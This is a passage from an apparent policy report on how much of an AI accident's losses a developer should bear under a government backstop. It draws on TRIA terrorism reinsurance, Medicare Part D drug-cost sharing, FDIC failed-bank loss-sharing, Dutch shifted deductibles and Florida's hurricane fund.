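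An insurer can still gain by concentrating risk, though less than it could under the 2003 terms. Suppose the insurer with $10bn of premiums sells another $100m of cover around a single landmark, which raises its claims from an attack there from $7bn to $12bn. Its deductible rises by just $20m, and its total bill by about $1bn. The government initially pays the other $4bn of the increase. A private reinsurer would charge a large part of the $100m to take on four-fifths of the added risk, whereas the government charges nothing in advance. Under the 2003 terms, the extra policies would have added only about $500m to the insurer's bill, so doubling the percentage has doubled the cost of concentrating risk. The higher deductible has almost no effect on this cost, because the insurer's claims already exceeded it before the extra policies were sold.

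An AI developer faces a similar temptation when it sells one model to more hospitals or banks. It keeps all the extra revenue but, under 10% coinsurance, pays only that share of the extra damages if the model fails everywhere at once. Coinsurance therefore affects both how carefully a developer builds a risky system and how widely it deploys it.

A company that insures itself through a captive is the closest match in TRIA to a developer's position. Captives earned $17.5bn of eligible premiums in 2024, about 5% of the total. If a property company insures a skyscraper with its own captive, the corporate group bears the 20% share and also has some control over the damage, because it decides on the barriers, the guards and the evacuation plan.

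Captives also show a weakness in tying the deductible to premiums. A captive that earned $50m in premiums would have a deductible of only $10m. If its parent's building suffered a $1bn loss in an attack large enough to pass the trigger, the captive would owe $208m and the government $792m. The parent has some say in what its captive charges, so it can influence the size of the deductible. For an AI developer with a captive, it would be safer to base the deductible on the developer's own revenue.

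An insurer can reinsure its 20% share, or its deductible, without reducing its federal payment. The only restriction is that reinsurance and federal money together may not exceed the insurer's losses. Any excess goes back to the Treasury, unless the insurer and its reinsurer have agreed otherwise. This rule stops an insurer from profiting from an attack, but doesn't require it to keep any stake in the size of the loss. An AI statute that copied the rule would let whoever holds the coinsurance share pass all of it on to others.

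### Subsidy, moral hazard and the defenders' reply

In a dissent printed with the committee's report, Rose calls TRIA "free reinsurance". The main evidence is that insurers collected about $56.7bn in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2023 while the government charged them nothing and bore the worst of the risk. Steve Ellis of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense argues, according to Legis1, that a private market would grow if the federal cover were not free. Congress has charged for such cover before. Under a federal riot-damage programme that began in 1968, insurers paid a premium and the government covered a percentage of their losses above a deductible. Private reinsurers eventually returned, and the programme closed in 1985.

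Any insurer of rare disasters will have many profitable years, so premiums without claims do not by themselves show a subsidy. The size of the premiums is better evidence. They averaged $2.7bn a year. In Webel's example of a $50bn attack, roughly the size of the insured losses on September 11, insurers would pay $22bn. Ignoring expenses and the cost of holding capital, the premiums would cover that amount every eight years. The United States has had one attack of that size in a quarter of a century. On this record, insurers could probably bear more of the losses than they do, although a single attack is a poor guide to how often attacks will happen or how large they will be.

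It is less clear that taxpayers provide the subsidy. If the Treasury collects the surcharges in full, it makes a profit on any attack below $58.7bn, and businesses across the country pay for the help the affected insurers receive. Taxpayers lose money in the largest attacks. A 0.5% yearly chance of a $100bn attack would cost them an expected $177m a year, and they receive no premium for taking that risk.

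Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, which represents insurers, credits TRIA with a part in nearly every office building, stadium and transport hub of the past two decades, "at almost no cost to the taxpayers" (Insurance Journal, 2026). He also argues that no insurer can model terrorists by itself, because they keep changing their tactics. Many of the businesses that would pay the surcharges also defend the programme. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents insurance buyers, has members in property, banking, energy, hotels and professional sport.

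The evidence for these benefits is mixed. In September 2002, before TRIA passed, a property industry survey found that $15.5bn of projects in 17 states had stalled or been cancelled because they lacked terrorism insurance, and the rating agency Moody's downgraded $4.5bn of securities backed by commercial mortgages. Yet the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that summer that prime office buildings were in demand. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2005 that TRIA had had little measurable effect on office construction or on bank lending for it, though it acknowledged that other economic changes could have hidden an effect. Canada considered a similar programme after September 11 and decided against it. There is a stronger case that ending TRIA now would be disruptive, because insurers have built their business around it for more than twenty years. GAO expects that without it they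 would limit their cover or leave some markets.

Moral hazard is a separate charge that would require evidence that property owners spent less on security because of TRIA, or that insurers concentrated more cover around likely targets than they would otherwise have done. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan showed that the programme's terms make such concentration profitable, which is a reason to expect it, but the premium figures in Rose's dissent don't show that it happened. In its statement, GAO raises moral hazard in connection with a possible cyber backstop, where companies might count on federal help instead of investing in their defences, and mentions a proposal to make help conditional on meeting security requirements.

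CSIS prefers a nuclear model for AI partly because of moral hazard in TRIA. But the features of TRIA most likely to cause moral hazard are the free federal cover and a surcharge that doesn't depend on how careful a company is. Insurers' 20% share of losses above the deductible reduces moral hazard. A government worried about the problem could therefore keep that share, charge a premium that varies with risk, and limit how much of the share companies may pass on.

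The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the programme, so no insurer has paid the 20% share alongside a federal payment and no policyholder has paid a surcharge. After a $50bn attack, Congress would face pressure to spare businesses the $39.2bn in surcharges that the law requires the Treasury to collect. If Congress waived them, taxpayers would bear the $28bn the government had paid, and insurers would owe no more than before.

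## Programmes that changed the share paid above a threshold

TRIA has never paid a claim, so evidence that paying a share of large losses changes behaviour has to come from other programmes. The best evidence is from Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people. In 2025 a new law tripled private insurers' share of the most expensive patients' drug costs, and insurers responded by covering fewer costly brand-name drugs. Total spending still rose sharply, partly because the same law made drugs cheaper for patients. Loans from failed US banks, Dutch health insurance and hurricane cover in Florida provide weaker evidence about behaviour, but they show practical problems with setting a share.

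### Medicare's drug plans

Medicare's drug benefit, called Part D, covers about 56 million people through private plans. Each plan bargains with drug manufacturers, chooses which drugs to cover and bears part of the cost. When a patient's spending passed a yearly threshold, the federal government used to pay most of the rest. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 changed this in two steps. The table shows who pays each further dollar for a brand-name drug above the threshold. The earlier figures come from Drug Channels (2026), a trade blog, and the latest from MedPAC's *The Medicare prescription drug program (Part D)* (2026). (MedPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.)

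| Who pays | Until 2023 | 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 15 cents | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| Medicare | 80 cents | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| The manufacturer | Nothing | Nothing | 20 cents |
| The patient | 5 cents | Nothing | Nothing |

For generic drugs, plans now pay 60 cents and Medicare 40.

MedPAC had recommended this kind of change in 2020 because it thought plans had too little reason to control costs. Between 2007 and 2023, plans' share of spending on basic benefits fell from 75% to less than 30%, while Medicare's payments above the threshold rose from about a quarter of the total to more than 70%.

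A plan could save money by covering the drug with the higher list price. Drug Channels cites an analysis by the research group 46brooklyn of Copaxone, a brand-name treatment for multiple sclerosis. In 2020 Copaxone cost a plan $13,187 a year and the generic version $21,226, although Copaxone cost Medicare more. Because of Copaxone's higher list price, the patient reached the threshold sooner, and Medicare paid 80% of the cost above it. Copaxone's manufacturer also paid the plan a rebate, which the maker of the generic did not.

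Plans reversed this choice when their share went up. *Medicare Part D formulary coverage of disease-modifying therapies for multiple sclerosis* (Li, Klebanoff and colleagues, 2026) tracked four of these therapies from 2013 to 2025. According to Drug Channels' account of the study, plans kept favouring the brands for years after generics appeared, then moved to almost universal coverage of the generics in 2025. The timing and direction fit the incentive, although Drug Channels notes that plans did not switch in every class of drug.

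A broader comparison found a similar pattern among brand-name drugs without a generic version. Zheng, Campbell and Patterson (2026), in *Changes in Medicare Part D coverage in competitive classes*, examined 59 of these drugs, all in classes where a plan can drop one brand and cover a rival. Their control group was commercial health plans, to which the new Part D terms don't apply.

| Type of plan | People whose plan covered the average drug, 2024 | 2026 |
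|---|---|---|
| Standalone Medicare drug plans | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Medicare plans combining medical and drug cover | 52.3% | 46.4% |
| Commercial plans | 71.4% | 70.3% |

Commercial coverage barely changed, so a general change in the drug market probably doesn't explain the result. But Medicare plans had been restricting more drugs since at least 2011, and the study can't separate the effect of the larger share from the effects of the law's other provisions. All three researchers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, and those companies would like to show that the law has reduced access to their products.

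Anderson, McEnany and Petry compared plans in 2025 with what earlier trends predicted and found no change in two common restrictions, requiring approval before a patient gets a drug and requiring the patient to try a cheaper one first. Deductibles changed the most. According to Drug Channels, they were 22% higher than predicted in standalone plans and 63% higher in combined plans. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Part D changes could lead to higher cost sharing* adds that the proportion of people in combined plans who pay a percentage of the price of brand-name drugs rose from 2.5% to 27.7% in one year. Some of this may discourage patients from using expensive drugs, but much of it moves the cost from the plan to the patient.

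### Why drug spending still rose

Total spending rose even though plans paid a larger share. Suzuki and Fout (2026) report in *Issues and potential policy directions in Part D* that spending before rebates rose by 22% in 2025, to $351bn, after a 5% increase the year before. Spending above the threshold grew from 43% of the total to 66%.

This doesn't show that the larger share had no effect, because the law raised the plan's share but also cut the patient's. Patients and their doctors decide how many drugs to use, and from 2025 a patient who reached $2,000 in out-of-pocket costs paid nothing more that year. Many reached the limit well before paying $2,000 themselves, because the extra benefits in more generous plans counted towards it. Half of them had paid about $960 or less.

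Low-income patients provide a rough comparison. Medicare already paid most of their share of drug costs, so the new limit made little difference to them. Spending per person rose by 10% in this group and by 26% among everyone else. Lower prices for patients probably explain a good part of the gap, but the two groups differ in health and in the drugs they take. Demand for new diabetes and weight-loss drugs was also growing quickly.

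The law also took away one of the plans' main tools. Below the limit, a plan can steer patients towards the cheaper of two rival drugs by charging them $10 for it and $50 for the other, but above the limit patients pay nothing for either. MedPAC has long argued that plans which take on more risk need the means to manage it. The remedies Suzuki and Fout discuss would keep the plans' share at 60% and give them more control, for example by letting them charge a fixed fee for some drugs even above the limit.

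Plans also raised their bids, the amounts they expect to need per member to provide the basic benefit. The average bid rose by nearly 180% in 2025 and by another 33% in 2026, to $239 a month. MedPAC attributes 82% of the first increase to the new division of costs, but 72% of the second to plans' expectation that spending would be higher. The number of standalone plans fell from 709 in 2024 to 360 in 2026. It had been falling since 2022, so plans' larger share of costs can't be the only cause.

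The government kept most of the increase out of patients' premiums. A 6% limit on yearly growth in the basic premium cost Medicare $33bn from 2024 to 2026, and a temporary subsidy for standalone plans cost another $10.7bn. As a result, Medicare's share of the expected cost of basic benefits rose from 74.5% to 86.8%, even though its share of each extra dollar above the threshold fell from 80 cents to 20 cents. This was possible because Medicare now pays mostly through a fixed monthly sum for each member. If a plan prevents $10,000 of spending on brand-name drugs above the threshold, it keeps $6,000, and Medicare's monthly payment to the plan for that patient stays the same.

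### A second threshold in failed-bank deals

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tries to find another bank to take over the failed bank's business. After the 2008 financial crisis, potential buyers feared losses on the loans they would take on. American Banker's *Recovery Puts FDIC 'Loss-Sharing' on Endangered List* quotes Edward Wehmer, head of the Chicago-area bank Wintrust, who doubted that anyone could bid without protection after "two days of on-site, watered-down due diligence". The FDIC therefore agreed to pay most of any later losses on the loans. By its own count, it did this for about three-quarters of the banks that failed between January 2009 and mid-May 2010.

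Under the early agreements, the FDIC paid 80% of losses up to a threshold and 95% above it. The threshold was generally the FDIC's own estimate of total losses on the loans. In some deals, the buyer also paid a first layer of losses in full, as with a deductible. The FDIC dropped the 95% tier from all agreements signed after 26 March 2010. The split in those agreements stayed at 80/20 for the life of the agreement, according to Jones Day's *FDIC Changes Loss-Sharing on Failed Bank P&As* (2010).

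Under the early agreements, the buyer's share of each further dollar of loss fell from 20 cents to five once losses were worse than expected.

| Total loss on the loans | Buyer pays under the early terms | Buyer pays under the later terms |
|---|---|---|
| $200m | $40m | $40m |
| $250m | $42.5m | $50m |
| $300m | $45m | $60m |

Suppose also that the buyer could cut the loss from $300m to $250m by spending $5m on staff to renegotiate loans with struggling borrowers. Under the later terms, it would save $10m, so it would hire them. Under the early terms, it would save only $2.5m, so it would let the loans go bad and leave the FDIC with another $47.5m of losses.

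The reported reasons for the change concern the FDIC's costs, not how buyers treated the loans. Mercer Capital, a firm that advises banks, listed it among several changes in terms made as bidding became more competitive and the FDIC tried to cut its costs. American Banker pointed out that the law requires the FDIC to take the least costly bid. Once buyers would accept less protection, the FDIC had to offer less. National Mortgage News reported that when TD Bank bought three failed Florida banks that April, the FDIC covered only half of the losses.

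Comparing loans from before and after March 2010 would mix the effect of the buyers' incentives with other differences. The later buyers took on different loans in a recovering economy, and some might have been more willing to bid because they were better at managing bad debts. Following the loans in one early agreement would be more informative, because it could show whether the buyer's efforts slackened as losses crossed the threshold. Even then, the agreements that crossed it would tend to be those with the worst loans.

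The FDIC used rules as well as the buyer's share to limit losses. For example, buyers needed its approval to sell covered loans in bulk, since a quick sale at a low price would have suited a bank that paid only a fifth of the loss. According to Banking Exchange, advisers to the banks said that no bulk sales had taken place in the first four years of the earliest agreements, because the FDIC had no reason to allow sales that would cause large losses. Such rules would partly hide the effect of a smaller share in data on buyers' behaviour.

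Time limits gave buyers a reason to declare doubtful loans bad while the cover lasted. Jones Day describes five-year cover for loans other than home mortgages. A buyer would pay 20% of a loss recorded in the fifth year but all of a loss recorded in the sixth. A backstop that stopped accepting claims after five years would similarly encourage a developer to settle claims generously just before the deadline.

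### Dutch patients who are sure to use up their deductible

Health economists have studied the weakness of deductibles in a setting where people know in advance that they will pass them. van Kleef, van de Ven and van Vliet (2009), in *Shifted deductibles for high risks*, start from the price that a patient really faces for treatment within the deductible:

> effective price = listed price × (1 − chance of passing the deductible by the end of the year)

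A patient with a 25% chance of passing the deductible faces an effective price of €75 for a €100 treatment, because in one case out of four they would have paid the full deductible anyway. For someone with a chronic illness who is certain to pass it, the effective price is zero from the first day of the year. A developer is in the same position if it knows early in an accident that the damage will exceed $1bn.

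Van Kleef and colleagues propose moving the deductible. Instead of paying the first €1,000, a chronically ill patient would pay nothing up to some starting point, then every euro of the next €1,000, and nothing after that. If the starting point is too low, the patient is still sure to pay the full €1,000, and if it is too high, the patient is sure to pay nothing. They therefore look for the starting point that makes what the patient ends up paying most uncertain, as measured by its variance.

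They tested this on the records of 36,408 adults insured with a Dutch sickness fund in the early 1990s. People with diabetes spent an average of €3,833 a year and would have paid €913 of an ordinary €1,000 deductible. The best starting point for them averaged €1,362, which would have cut their average payment to €529. Among the tenth of the sample with the highest expected costs, individually chosen starting points lowered the average payment from €913 to €491 and made its variance 4.8 times as large. Basing the starting point on age alone achieved 60% of that reduction, with a variance four times as large as under the ordinary deductible.

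These people all had full cover, so the study calculates what they would have paid under a shifted deductible for the treatment they received. It doesn't observe whether they would have used less. The claim that people spend more carefully when their bill is uncertain rests on earlier research, including a large American experiment in which people who had to pay part of the cost used less medical care. Van Kleef and colleagues say that this evidence is strong for people who are already ill, but much weaker on whether cost sharing leads people to avoid illness. For a developer, that would correspond to better evidence that cost sharing encourages containing a loss than that it encourages preventing one.

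### What Florida's insurers choose

Florida lets home insurers choose what share of their hurricane losses above a threshold they pay themselves. The state set up the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers, and every company that insures homes there must buy reinsurance from it. According to *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026), the insurer pays all its losses up to a threshold called the retention. Above that, the fund pays 45%, 75% or 90%, depending on the insurer's choice, until it reaches a maximum. The insurer pays all losses beyond that point.

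In the 2024–25 contract year, an insurer that paid the fund $1m and chose 90% cover had a retention of $6.3m and could receive up to $11.9m. It therefore bore all of its first $6.3m of losses, 10% of its losses between $6.3m and about $19.5m, and all of its losses above that.

Ninety per cent of insurers, with 96% of the premiums, choose the 90% option, which leaves them with the smallest share of the losses. The main attraction is probably the price. The fund says its cover usually costs less than comparable private reinsurance because it adds no charge for profit or for bearing risk and pays no federal tax. An insurer that kept 55% of the losses in this layer would have to hold more capital or buy more expensive cover elsewhere.

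Many insurers also reinsure part of their retention, the losses they are supposed to bear themselves, just as a developer might resell its coinsurance share. Collier and colleagues cite an estimate that insurers spend up to half of their reinsurance budgets on cover below the retention.

The insurers' choices don't show whether keeping a larger share of losses makes them take more care. The options did not change, so there is no before and after to compare, and insurers that chose 90% cover may differ from the few that didn't. Insurers can charge less for houses with stronger roofs, though they can't control the hurricanes themselves. The fund gives them some reason to do so whichever option they choose, because its premiums depend on catastrophe models and on where the insured homes are.

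### How far the cases carry over to AI developers

Like AI developers, Medicare's plans are profit-seeking companies that employ people to work out what each rule will cost them. They changed a costly habit soon after their share went up. But they make the same decisions about millions of prescriptions and see the results within months. A developer would be spending money to contain an accident that has perhaps a 1% chance of happening in a given year. It would have no claims data for judging whether the money was well spent, and its managers could easily put off the spending in favour of something that earned revenue this quarter.

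In another respect, a developer might respond more strongly than a plan, because it can usually switch off its own model. A plan can't stop a doctor from prescribing an expensive drug once the patient has passed the limit.

A plan that drops a drug annoys its own members, who can switch plans the following year, but many victims of an AI accident would have no such option. Plans also moved part of their new costs onto patients through higher deductibles. A developer bearing a larger share of losses might similarly tighten the limits on its liability in customer contracts instead of making its system safer.

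Fixed payments like Medicare's monthly ones could make a larger share affordable. In the running example, raising the developer's share from 10% to 20% would add $49m a year to its expected bill. The government could pay the developer that amount each year, and would expect to save the same amount on accidents. The payment would not depend on the size of any loss, so the developer would still save twenty cents of every dollar of damage it prevented above the deductible. However, this would not help a developer that could not find the extra $4.9bn after an accident.

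The bank agreements resemble the aftermath of an AI accident more than the accident itself. The buyer of a failed bank did not make the bad loans, but it spent years deciding which borrowers to pursue and which debts to write off. A developer would face comparable work in tracing victims, repairing customers' systems and settling claims. If its share fell to 5% at that stage, the government would need approval rights like the FDIC's over large settlements. Placing the drop at the expected loss would be especially risky for AI, because nobody can reliably estimate that loss. The FDIC's method of changing terms would be easier to copy. The FDIC kept its existing agreements and applied the new split only to later ones, and a legislature could apply a higher share only to models released after a certain date.

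The Dutch diagnosis fits AI accidents well, but the remedy does not. Suppose an accident's final loss is equally likely to be any amount up to $100bn. It then has a 1% chance of falling within a $1bn deductible, whether that deductible covers the first $1bn or the range from $50bn to $51bn. Either way, a small reduction in the damage saves the developer an average of one cent on the dollar. To give the developer the same average incentive as a 10% share, the deductible would have to be $10bn wide. If it ran from $45bn to $55bn, it would cost the developer an average of $5bn per accident, the same as a 10% share. But once the damage passed $55bn, the developer would save nothing by preventing more.

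A shifted deductible works better for chronically ill patients because their insurer can partly predict their spending. But even with two years of earlier bills, van Kleef and colleagues' statistical model explained only 17% of the variation in spending. An AI backstop would have to be designed without data from earlier catastrophes, so a share that applies at every size of loss is safer than a deductible that has to be placed correctly.

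Florida's experience suggests that developers offered a choice of shares at low prices would nearly all take the smallest. Full prices might produce more varied choices. Suppose the government believed that every developer had a 1% yearly chance of a $50bn accident, and charged $49m a year less to those that accepted a 20% share instead of 10%. A developer that put its own risk at 0.5% would expect the larger share to cost it only $24.5m a year, so it would accept. One that put its risk at 2% would expect the larger share to cost it $98m a year, so it would refuse. The government would learn something about each developer's beliefs from its choice, but the developers most likely to cause an accident would have the weakest incentive to contain it. A legislature could avoid that by setting a minimum share for everyone and letting developers choose only whether to go above it.
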